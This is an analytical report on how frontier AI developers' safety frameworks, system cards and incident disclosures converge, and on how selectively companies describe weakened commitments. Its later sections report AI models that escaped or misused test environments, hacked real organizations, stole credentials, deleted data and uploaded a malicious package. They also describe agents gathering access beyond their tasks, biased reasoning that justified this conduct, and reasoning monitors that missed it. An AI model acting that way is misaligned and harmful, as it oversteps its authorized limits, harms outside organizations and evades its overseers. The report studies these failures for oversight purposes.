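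A legal minimum can also make companies more alike by leading them to weaken earlier promises. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, the interval in both SB 53 and the EU Code, and explained in its changelog that it was aligning with "regulatory obligations". Until June 2026, xAI had a numerical limit on how often a model could give dishonest answers in the MASK test. It replaced the limit with general criteria for accepting "systemic risk", the EU's term. The old limit of one dishonest answer in two was lenient, but outsiders could check it.

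SB 53 may also encourage imitation directly. Developers must describe how they approach "industry-consensus best practices", so their staff have to find out what other companies are doing. Future similarities could therefore come from both coercive and mimetic pressure.

### Why good practices did not spread

The frameworks' content differs much more than METR's list suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

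A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Safeguards and other treatment of risk | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | 22 |

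If companies freely copied whatever looked responsible, the gap between them should be smaller, especially in governance, where copying is often easy. Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer overseeing its policy since 2023. In 2025, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25%, and the other eight companies scored less or nothing. Appointing such an executive takes far less work than inventing a new safeguard, and Anthropic had already published a description of the job.

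Six companies had all nine of METR's elements, but none scored above 34%. Meyer and Rowan's theory could explain this gap. A company gains most of the legitimacy by publishing a framework with the expected headings, and detailed promises mainly limit what it can do later. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development.

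Another, less cynical explanation is that eight of the twelve companies had not yet issued a second version of their frameworks when Stelling and colleagues published their scores in December 2025, so they had had little opportunity to adopt what others had written. The 54% is also a demanding comparison. It takes the highest score on each criterion separately, so even companies that copied one another a good deal would fall short of it. The scores involve judgment, and they measure written commitments, not what companies do.

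The frameworks also shared some gaps. Most scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk was acceptable. Companies may have copied a template that lacked these parts. But a precise limit on acceptable risk is difficult to calculate and legally awkward to publish, so each company could easily have left it out independently.

### What companies say about their own revisions

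When a company revises its framework, it usually publishes a changelog or blog post describing the changes. Zhu tested how complete these accounts are by tracing 710 commitments through twelve revisions at seven companies. A change counted as material if it affected what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who carried it out, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result.

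For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. Some accounts gave only part of this information. For instance, a company might say that it had adjusted its safeguards but not whether it had tightened or loosened them.

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account, and these contained 392 material changes. The accounts described 140 of them properly, covered 134 partly and left out 118. Zhu therefore calculated two rates of silence. The strict rate counts a partial description as silence, and the lenient rate doesn't:

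strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

lenient rate = 118 / 392 = 30%

The strict rate ranged from 48% for Google DeepMind's latest revision to 86% for Microsoft's. The other four revisions were xAI's and came with no account.

In 2025, OpenAI replaced a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" with a discretionary clause about outside evaluations. The twelve changes listed in its changelog did not include this one. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version dropped the numerical example and compared progress with "historical rates". DeepMind said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

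Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and including these in the total lowers that share to about 48%.

Companies were less open about changes that loosened their commitments than about changes that strengthened them. In Zhu's counts, 70% of the loosening changes were silent on the strict measure, compared with 52% of the strengthening ones.

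| Type of change | Described with its direction | Partly described | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved (187 changes) | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Strengthened (54 changes) | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| Newly added (151 changes) | 38% | 35% | 27% |

Companies left out the two kinds of change almost equally often, but they were more likely to mention a loosened commitment vaguely, without saying that they had loosened it.

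Zhu considered two explanations, structural secrecy and decoupling. Diane Vaughan used the first term in her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster to describe how specialists in a large organization each see only their own part of the work. Structural secrecy could make a changelog incomplete, because its writers don't know about every change, but it wouldn't make them miss more of the unfavorable ones. Decoupling could, since an organization that wants to look responsible has a reason to advertise what it adds and say less about what it relaxes. Zhu therefore found that decoupling fit the pattern better, but didn't claim that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write changelogs may just be more enthusiastic about the new commitments they worked on.

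This is a looser use of decoupling than Meyer and Rowan's, which refers to a gap between formal policy and actual work. Zhu compared published documents with each other, so the results show that companies describe their revisions selectively, but not whether they follow their frameworks.

The method has other limits. A Claude model made the first pass through the commitments and other Claude models checked the results, so Anthropic's own models helped to judge Anthropic and its rivals. No other person coded the changes independently of Zhu, who also wrote the rules and settled disagreements. Two of the models often disagreed with Zhu's final codes on whether a description was full, partial or missing, mostly over where to draw the line between full and partial. By a common statistical standard, their agreement with Zhu was too low to support even tentative conclusions on that question. When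 Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

The difference between weakened and strengthened commitments remained after that review, and it appeared in seven of the eight revisions that had an account. But some of those comparisons rest on very few cases. OpenAI, for example, strengthened only two commitments. Zhu had no figures from other industries, so we don't know whether 64% is unusually high.

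Anthropic has published redlines, which are marked-up copies showing every edit, for five of its policy revisions. Zhu counted these revisions as having no silent changes and left them out of the 64%. But Anthropic didn't publish a redline for its largest revision, in February 2026. Readers can also easily miss a redline. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that Anthropic's version history page didn't explicitly highlight changes to one early promise, although a linked redline discussed them.

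Selective accounts of policy changes may also affect what rivals copy. A rival's staff who read only the announcement may copy the new commitments and miss the ones the company loosened. If they compare the old and new policies in full, they may conclude that they can loosen their own commitments without attracting much attention.

### Clauses that refer to competitors

Some companies' safety policies take competitors into account. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen organizations with frameworks judged the risk of their models partly by comparison with competitors' models. These were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, though Microsoft and Amazon referred to competitors only indirectly.

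OpenAI's version is the most detailed. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

A competitor clause is unusual because the company announces in advance that it may respond to its peers, which means that b, the strength of that response in the reflection formula, may be above zero. If several companies with such clauses relaxed their safeguards after a rival did, we would not need hidden copying to explain it.

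Suppose four developers have safeguards that rate 8 out of 10, and each has a policy that lets it go as low as one point above its weakest comparable rival. A fifth developer then releases a similar model with safeguards that rate 3. The other four can now drop to 4 without breaking their policies, so the least careful company has set the standard for everyone, even though none of the others wanted to be last.

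The companies defend these clauses by arguing that strong safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can use another that is just as capable. Williams and colleagues point out that this is true only if criminals know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The argument is weaker still for accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous health advice, because the harm grows with the number of people who use poorly protected models. A company may also lower its safeguards when it shouldn't because it overestimates a rival's model or underestimates the rival's safeguards.

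Meta's 2025 framework also defined its highest risk level by comparison with other models. A model reached that level only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". If two companies had equally dangerous models, neither would meet the definition, because criminals could use one in place of the other.

Clauses that give companies more flexibility in their safety policies may have spread by imitation. Anthropic's first policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, and Anthropic broadened this exception in October 2024. Google DeepMind added a provision about competitors in February 2025, and OpenAI added one that April. The order is consistent with the other two following Anthropic, but the wording and conditions differ considerably. All three were also racing to release similar products, which could have led each to want more flexibility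 independently.

Until February 2026, Anthropic started from a high standard that it could lower if others did less. Williams and Freund explain that it now starts from a lower standard and will adopt stronger measures if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic justifies this in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force from July as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to improve safety and the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

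The new approach has a different weakness, which is that developers can get stuck waiting for one another. In the example, suppose all four developers start at 4 and each promises to move to 8 once the others have. All four might prefer to be at 8 and still remain at 4. Anthropic has partly addressed this by promising to make a significant effort to match any single competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost. But it has not promised to delay a model while it makes that effort.

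Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Zhu's data include four later revisions, from Meta and Google DeepMind in April, xAI in June and Naver in July. Excluding new commitments, 46% of Meta's material changes loosened a commitment, compared with 38% of Google DeepMind's, 71% of xAI's and 73% of Naver's. The figures for Meta and Google DeepMind don't suggest a rush to follow Anthropic, and xAI had already loosened more commitments than it strengthened in 2025.

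However, one of Meta's changes was the kind that Williams and Freund feared. Its response to a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta disclosed this in its changelog six weeks after Anthropic's revision, but it may have decided on the change before that revision.

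## How similar system cards and evaluation reports are

Companies use system cards to report the results of tests they committed to in their safety frameworks. Two cards can have the same layout but cover different tests, or report different conclusions from the same tests. Similar layouts and similar conclusions are evidence of different things, because a company can easily copy a rival's headings, whereas matching conclusions may only mean that the models have similar abilities.

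### Different headings, similar topics

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found 947 different section names in the documentation of 105 AI models. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under 8.

This variety suggests that developers don't copy one another's layouts, but only five of the 105 models came from leading developers: Google's Gemini 3, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. The other 100 documents were model cards from Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model, and a small research group has little reason to follow OpenAI's format. The 947 names therefore mostly reflect how the wider field writes its documents.

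The headings also varied more than the topics. Whatever the headings, over 90% of the Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture, its computing requirements and how the developer measured its performance. About 65% covered safety evaluations, often superficially, and only about 20% covered interpretability, the study of how a model works internally.

The five leading developers emphasized different topics. xAI concentrated on whether its model refused harmful requests and resisted manipulation. Meta gave more space to its model's environmental footprint, while Anthropic included an assessment of its model's welfare. Because there is no standard layout, it would be fairly good evidence of copying if an unusual heading or chapter order spread from one developer to another.

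OpenAI may have followed Anthropic in moving one chapter of its system cards closer to the front. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, put the chapter on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tenth, starting on page 71. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, put it second, where Anthropic already had its equivalent chapter. But OpenAI also had its own reason to make the chapter more prominent, since Astra was its first model to reach the highest risk level for cybersecurity.

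### How companies can share a score but disclose different things

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed each of 100 items, such as the sources of their training data. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Five of the companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group concerned with AI safety, and all five scored in the middle.

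Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. With that shared incentive, each company could end up in the middle without copying the others or coordinating with them through the Forum. DeepSeek and Alibaba were in the same middle group, though neither is among the Forum members in the index, so membership isn't needed to explain a middling score.

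The five companies' scores were further apart in the first index, in 2023, when Meta and OpenAI scored well above average and Amazon well below it. The scores later converged partly because Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14 between 2024 and 2025, while Amazon lost only 2. However, the 2025 index used a revised list of items, which may account for some of the change.

Similar scores are weak evidence of similar disclosures. Suppose two companies each disclose 36 of the 100 items.

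| Items both disclose | Items only one discloses | Items neither discloses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 28 |
| 13 | 46 | 41 |
| 36 | 0 | 64 |

Both companies score 36 in every row, but they have no disclosures in common in the first row and all of them in common in the last. The middle row shows roughly the overlap we would expect if each company chose its items at random.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures overlapped almost as much as possible. Anthropic disclosed everything OpenAI did except its rewards for reporting flaws in its AI and how it keeps and deletes data, and it disclosed more besides. Amazon and Google also had similar practices.

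This overlap could come from copying, but it could also arise because some items are easier to disclose than others. If every company starts with the easiest items, a more open company will disclose everything a less open one does. Copying would be a better explanation if the two companies shared items that hardly any other company disclosed.

The choice of items also affects which companies look alike. Mamirov and colleagues, who used AI models to score documentation, gave both xAI and Anthropic about 80%. In Wan and colleagues' index, xAI scored 14, while Anthropic was in a group that averaged 36. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks. Wan and colleagues devoted 34 of their 100 items to the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, and companies disclosed little about those.

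### Two cards published two days apart

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, on September 1, two days before OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had little time to copy from Anthropic's card, which is more than 200 pages long, so any similarities between the two probably come from earlier cards, private contact or common causes.

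The table compares only these two cards. Google's documentation for Gemini 3 dates from 2025, so it could differ from the September cards only because of the months between them.

| | Anthropic, September 1 | OpenAI, September 3 | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, misalignment | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement, misalignment | Yes |
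| Benchmarks named | Include ExploitGym, HealthBench and MASK | Include ExploitGym and HealthBench | Partly |
| Outside evaluators named in the summary or headings | METR | AISI and Apollo Research | No |
| Incidents | The July disclosures, and a model that read files outside its test environment | A test informed by the Hugging Face intrusion, and a section on unintended communication between agents | Partly |
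| Form of the conclusion | Whether the model reaches the company's own thresholds, plus an overall level of alignment risk | Whether the model reaches the company's own thresholds | Largely |

The match in severe risks is unsurprising because the companies' safety frameworks and the law required them to cover much the same risks. The overlap in benchmarks is more interesting because the companies had many to choose from. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reported results on ExploitBench, Terminal-Bench 4.0, OSWorld 2.0 and AutomationBench, all of which are in Anthropic's card.

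Competition gives companies a reason to use the same tests. Anthropic generally takes the figures for rivals' models from the rivals' own published results or from public leaderboards, so to show that its model does better, it has to use a test that its rivals have also used. For example, Anthropic has adopted HealthBench, a set of medical questions that OpenAI created in 2025. This benefits readers because they can compare the two companies' models.

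A biology test is harder to interpret. Anthropic's September card includes a test in which the model predicts whether altered shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, can still package genetic material. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on October 30, lists a test with almost the same name. OpenAI may have adopted Anthropic's test, one supplier may have provided both, or the companies may have built different tests of the same skill.

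### Conclusions that only partly match

Anthropic and OpenAI each judge their models against thresholds they wrote themselves. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 met the first of its two thresholds, meaning it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon. It found that the model fell short of the second, which is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for biological and chemical risk, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI defines High, the level below Critical, in similar terms to Anthropic's first threshold. The two conclusions match in substance, probably because the models have similar abilities and the definitions are alike.

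OpenAI and Anthropic reached different conclusions about AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Eight days later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disagreed with Anthropic's decision, noting that METR had just estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times.

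In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, Anthropic had supported a similar conclusion by noting that its measures didn't show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. METR's central estimate was only slightly below that level. A model can therefore stay "below the threshold" from one card to the next while the evidence moves much closer to it.

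It is unclear whether the companies' conclusions about cybersecurity match. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating, Critical, which means that with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In its summary, Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 only with its own earlier models, saying it had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. Readers can't tell from that summary whether Mythos 5.1 would count as Critical under OpenAI's definition.

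### Evaluators who work for several companies

The labs' evaluators overlapped more after September. Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2 includes a section on tests by AISI, which had also tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. Few organizations have the staff and access to test the most powerful models, so this overlap is weak evidence of copying.

Companies also influence what evaluators write in the cards. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic could then edit before METR approved the final text. METR received no payment for the work. Its observations dated from September 23, but the summary came out on November 9, four days after METR published a separate assessment based on much more internal information. METR directed readers to that assessment for its broader view, which the card did not include.

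Evaluators can also publish their own reports. SecureBio, an outside biology tester for OpenAI, described its work in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received early access on October 26 and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. One version it tested had OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off. That version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, although early versions of GPT-6 Astra had usually refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the other layers of protection had concealed the weakness in the model's own refusals.

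### How shared tests create shared blind spots

If several companies publish clean results from the same test, their agreement may look more reassuring than it should. Suppose that, before any testing, a dangerous tendency is equally likely to be present in all leading models, because developers train them in similar ways, or absent from all of them. Each test misses the tendency 20% of the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm.

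If the tests fail independently, the probability that the tendency is present after n clean results is:

0.2ⁿ / (1 + 0.2ⁿ)

If all the companies use the same test and it fails for all of them together, the later results add nothing to the first.

| Companies with clean results | Independent tests | Same test with the same flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 4% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 17% |

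Real tests fall between these extremes, because models can respond differently to the same test. The effect applies to evaluators as well as benchmarks, so five companies that hire the same evaluator may get reports with the same omission.

Anthropic wrote that its pre-release tests "did not anticipate" the incidents in the summer of 2026. It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. The exercises came from Irregular, the contractor Anthropic shared with OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI added a test for this kind of behavior only after the Hugging Face intrusion, so its earlier tests probably had a similar gap.

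Anthropic's older cards had described models that interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing, and models that pursued a task recklessly. For example, Claude Fable 5 had found reasons to fix prices in a business simulation after calling price-fixing unethical. Anthropic considers the July incidents more serious forms of these behaviors. So the earlier tests had found the right kinds of problem, but had not shown how severe they could become in a realistic setting. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low". In the September 1 card, it raised the rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

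Several safeguards can also fail together if they depend on the same evidence. Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught the incidents. These monitors would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems under attack as simulated. Monitors that could block actions in real time reliably caught this kind of behavior.

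Shared benchmarks can also stop being useful for every company at once. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the test can no longer show whether OpenAI's next model is better at hacking. Once rivals also score 100%, it won't show whose model is more dangerous either.

Private tests reduce these problems but make cards harder to compare. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's Bio-Probe, which asks a model to predict which biological hypotheses an experiment will support. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so a model can't have memorized the answers. Anthropic can't run the same test unless OpenAI or the academics share the results, so readers can't compare the two companies' models on this skill. Using both shared and private tests would let readers compare models while reducing the chance that every company misses the same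 problem.

### Imitation or learning?

After the summer incidents, Anthropic built tests that recreate parts of them. In one, the only solution to a hacking exercise lies outside the permitted scope. Others can't be completed unless the model probes or breaks out of its test environment. Another is inspired by parts of OpenAI's models' attack on Hugging Face.

In the recreated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's new test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These percentages don't show which company's models are safer, because the tests are different.

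Anthropic probably would not have built its Hugging Face scenario without OpenAI's disclosure. Whether this counts as imitation depends on what Anthropic took from the disclosure. A company learns from a rival when it uses facts about the rival's incident to investigate its own models, which it would have the same reason to do even if the rival had never built a test. It imitates the rival if it adds a test mainly because the rival has one, and would have done so without knowing any details of the incident.

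By this criterion, Anthropic was learning, because its own models had just failed in a similar way and it used details of the attack to look for further weaknesses. It also published results that reflected badly on its newest models, which a company interested only in appearances would have been less likely to do. The dates support this conclusion, since Anthropic's September 1 card had a section on hacking outside the permitted scope two days before OpenAI published the results of its new test.

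OpenAI was learning from its own incident, but it also used the results to promote Astra. It cited the fall from 48% to 0% in its launch announcement as evidence that Astra was its most aligned model. Six days later, OpenAI revised the Astra card to clarify how the test related to the Hugging Face incident and to the model's training. It added that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The link to training matters because a model that has practised on similar tasks may pass the test without becoming safer elsewhere.

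Anthropic's results have a different weakness. Its newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. The test doesn't show whether they would do the same on the real internet if the evidence about whether it was real were mixed.

Learning from the same incidents can also make companies' tests more alike. Anthropic's November card includes a test of whether the model will publish harmful content to public package registries, the sites where programmers download shared code. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to one of these sites in the spring or summer, and 15 systems installed it. If other developers add the same test, they will all be better prepared for a repeat of that incident, but not for a different one. They also can't build tests from incidents their rivals never disclose.

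### How to measure shared wording

Mamirov and colleagues compared headings, and Wan and colleagues compared the items that companies disclosed. Neither study measured how much wording the companies' cards share, so direct evidence of copied text is missing from both. A researcher could measure this by listing every sequence of eight words in each card and calculating:

similarity = sequences in both cards / different sequences in the two cards combined

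If two cards each had 50,000 different sequences and shared 1,000, the similarity would be 1,000 / 99,000, or about 1%. That figure would need a baseline, because companies reuse a lot of their own text. Both of Anthropic's September cards, for example, say "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak", with identical wording apart from a hyphen. Mowshowitz found no meaningful changes in the training section of the November card. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz also describes skipping parts of OpenAI's card that had to be there in case something went wrong but looked exactly as expected.

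The researcher would also need to remove text that both companies took from other sources, such as terms from California's SB 53, descriptions of public benchmarks and summaries by outside evaluators. For example, METR's summary of its Mythos 5.2 tests appears both in Anthropic's card and on METR's website.

The researcher could use the two September cards to separate copying from common causes in the remaining text. OpenAI could have read Anthropic's earlier cards while writing the Astra card, but it had only two days to read the one from September 1. The researcher could look for wording that was new in the Astra card and check when Anthropic first used it. If much of it first appeared in Anthropic's earlier cards and almost none in the September 1 card, copying would be a good explanation. If just as much first appeared in the September 1 card, the companies were more likely drawing on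 the same events, rules or advisers.

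## Whether companies describe incidents and risks in the same way

Two companies can explain their accidents in the same way but in different words, which a count of shared word sequences would miss. To find this similarity, we need to compare framing: the cause a company names, the party it holds responsible, how severe it says the event was and the lesson it draws. Two accounts of the same incident can be framed very differently and both be true. For example, one could say that a misconfiguration left a test machine connected to the internet, and another that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company after recognizing that the company was real. Readers of the first account would be more likely to think that the test needs fixing, while readers of the second would be more likely to think that the model does.

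### Four first accounts

The table compares the first accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and Meta on six questions: who acted, what caused the event, how bad it was, what the model intended, what would have stopped it, and what should follow. Meta gave reporters only a short statement, so its column relies on the version in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

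| | OpenAI, July 21 | Anthropic, July 30 | AISI, August 4 | Meta, August 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model | Three Claude models | Agents running Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | One of Meta's models |
| What caused it? | The models exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet | A misunderstanding with Irregular left internet access open | AISI's own test design, a very hard task and a persistent agent | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
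| How bad was it? | "Unprecedented" | Access to three organizations' real systems, through basic techniques | Serious and new, but with no resulting harm found | Similar to other companies' cases |
| What did the model intend? | To get the test's solutions | To finish an exercise it believed was simulated | To finish the task, though what it believed was unclear | Not stated |
| What would have stopped it? | Better containment, monitoring and alignment | Checks on internet access, live monitoring, a clearer prompt | Tighter network controls and live monitoring | By implication, a correct configuration |
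| What should follow? | Stricter controls, and more defenders using OpenAI's models | Similar reviews at other labs, and tougher standards for test environments | New rules for AISI's tests, and better basic security everywhere | An investigation |

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all said that the filters protecting ordinary users were off during the tests. The filters were off for the same reason in each case, because a filter that blocks hacking also hides how well a model can hack. None of the three could have explained the event properly without mentioning that the filters were off. Mentioning it also reassures customers, because it implies that the products they use are safer than the models tested.

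Both companies later tested that implication. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its models in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it reported in July. It also tested auto mode, a safeguard in its coding product that checks each action before the model takes it. Auto mode would have blocked 66% of the actions by Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those by the internal research model.

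The same three organizations also agreed that the models had been trying to complete their assigned tasks, which makes an incident sound more like excessive diligence than rebellion. OpenAI's description of its models as "hyperfocused" on the test was incomplete. By August 26, it had found that some agents had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials that might help the whole group. One agent wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Anthropic still held after weeks of further study that its models had never strayed from their exercises. The two companies gave similar first answers, but only Anthropic's stayed the same after further study. This is easier to explain if each company was reporting its own early reading of the transcripts rather than copying the other.

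All three also wanted testers to do better, but each drew a lesson that suited its own position. OpenAI invited security teams to use its models. Anthropic, which had just finished searching its records, asked other labs to search theirs. AISI, a government body, recommended a free official warning service and basic precautions with outside code. OpenAI wrote on July 21 that safety "must keep pace" with capabilities, and AISI used the same three words two weeks later, but the phrase is too common to be good evidence of copying.

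Meta borrowed more openly from other companies' disclosures, describing its model's behavior mainly by comparing it to what they had reported. Readers had to look up those reports to get any idea of what had happened. Irregular made similar comparisons, telling Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed and that it had not involved a "sandbox escape". This likened Meta's incident to Anthropic's and distinguished it from OpenAI's, which was more alarming than Anthropic's at the time.

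The accounts differ most over responsibility. AISI blamed its own decision to allow internet access. Anthropic described a misunderstanding on both sides and said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Meta attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular. In her letter, Blunt Rochester rejected that emphasis and raised questions about Meta's own containment, monitoring and approval of tests with reduced safeguards. If Meta took its explanation from Anthropic, it left out Anthropic's acceptance of some of the blame.

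### The four differences Anthropic listed

Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report, then listed four ways its own incidents differed. In the third, it contrasted an operational failure, a fault in how people set up and ran the test, with an alignment failure, in which the model itself behaves in ways its developers don't want.

| Difference claimed on July 30 | What later evidence showed |
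|---|---|
| Anthropic found its incidents through its own review, and the affected organizations had not noticed them | True, though OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review and the first search missed a fourth incident |
| Claude used an open connection, while OpenAI's models exploited a new flaw | Both companies' longer reports support this |
| Claude's incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure | Anthropic abandoned this view |
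| Its newest model stopped when it realized its target was real | True of the original run, but the model kept attacking in most re-runs |

The first difference doesn't clearly favor Anthropic. Hugging Face detected the attack by OpenAI's models as it happened, whereas Claude's earliest known intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months. The second difference is the most solid, and it matters because a model that can break out of a sealed environment is harder to contain than one that uses access that was left open.

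Anthropic relied heavily on the fourth difference when it expressed "cautious optimism" about preventing such incidents. Staff checked this difference by restarting the research model from points in the original transcript and letting it continue. The model kept attacking in most of these runs, so Anthropic concluded that the model's original decision to stop may have been lucky.

### How Anthropic corrected its account

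Anthropic revised its explanation in two steps. On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) identified the two alignment problems as recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is already doing.

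Anthropic also wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". In July, it had based those claims on the reasoning that the models wrote down as they worked. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic had largely accepted that the model believed this.

For the September report, staff tested whether the evidence available to Mythos 5 supported that belief. They showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognized such signs at only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but rarely did so while working on the task.

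The researchers then tested whether the belief affected the model's behavior. They re-ran the transcript from just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading its malicious package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of re-runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of re-runs, with or without the added signs. This suggests that a false belief was not the main cause, since weakening it did not change the behavior.

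Mythos 5 gave up its original plan only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of the re-runs. Reminders to stay within the exercise worked best immediately before its next action, when it stopped 90% of the time. It stopped only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

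These experiments don't settle what Mythos 5 believed, because the re-runs began partway through a transcript that already contained bad behavior and other AI models graded most of the answers. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. But the results do show that July's explanation, that a misinformed model acted reasonably on what it had been told, was too generous.

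The September report also traced part of the cause to Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. One had practised on tasks that it couldn't legitimately complete, and earned a reward only for accepting failure. The other, trained without these tasks, scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks that leaving out the tasks was a mistake and probably made Mythos 5 worse than its newer models. An outsider reading the July post would have blamed a loose connection at a contractor, and could not have guessed that a choice about usability had played a part.

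The reported severity changed too. In July, Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 had taken credentials and got into a database. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

### Did OpenAI's revision influence Anthropic's?

OpenAI changed its framing in the same direction slightly earlier. On July 21, it had presented the attack mainly as evidence of what advanced models could now do. By August 26, it was calling its models' actions "misaligned" and saying the incident "should never have occurred". It also disclosed that its system for monitoring models' reasoning, which had not been running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

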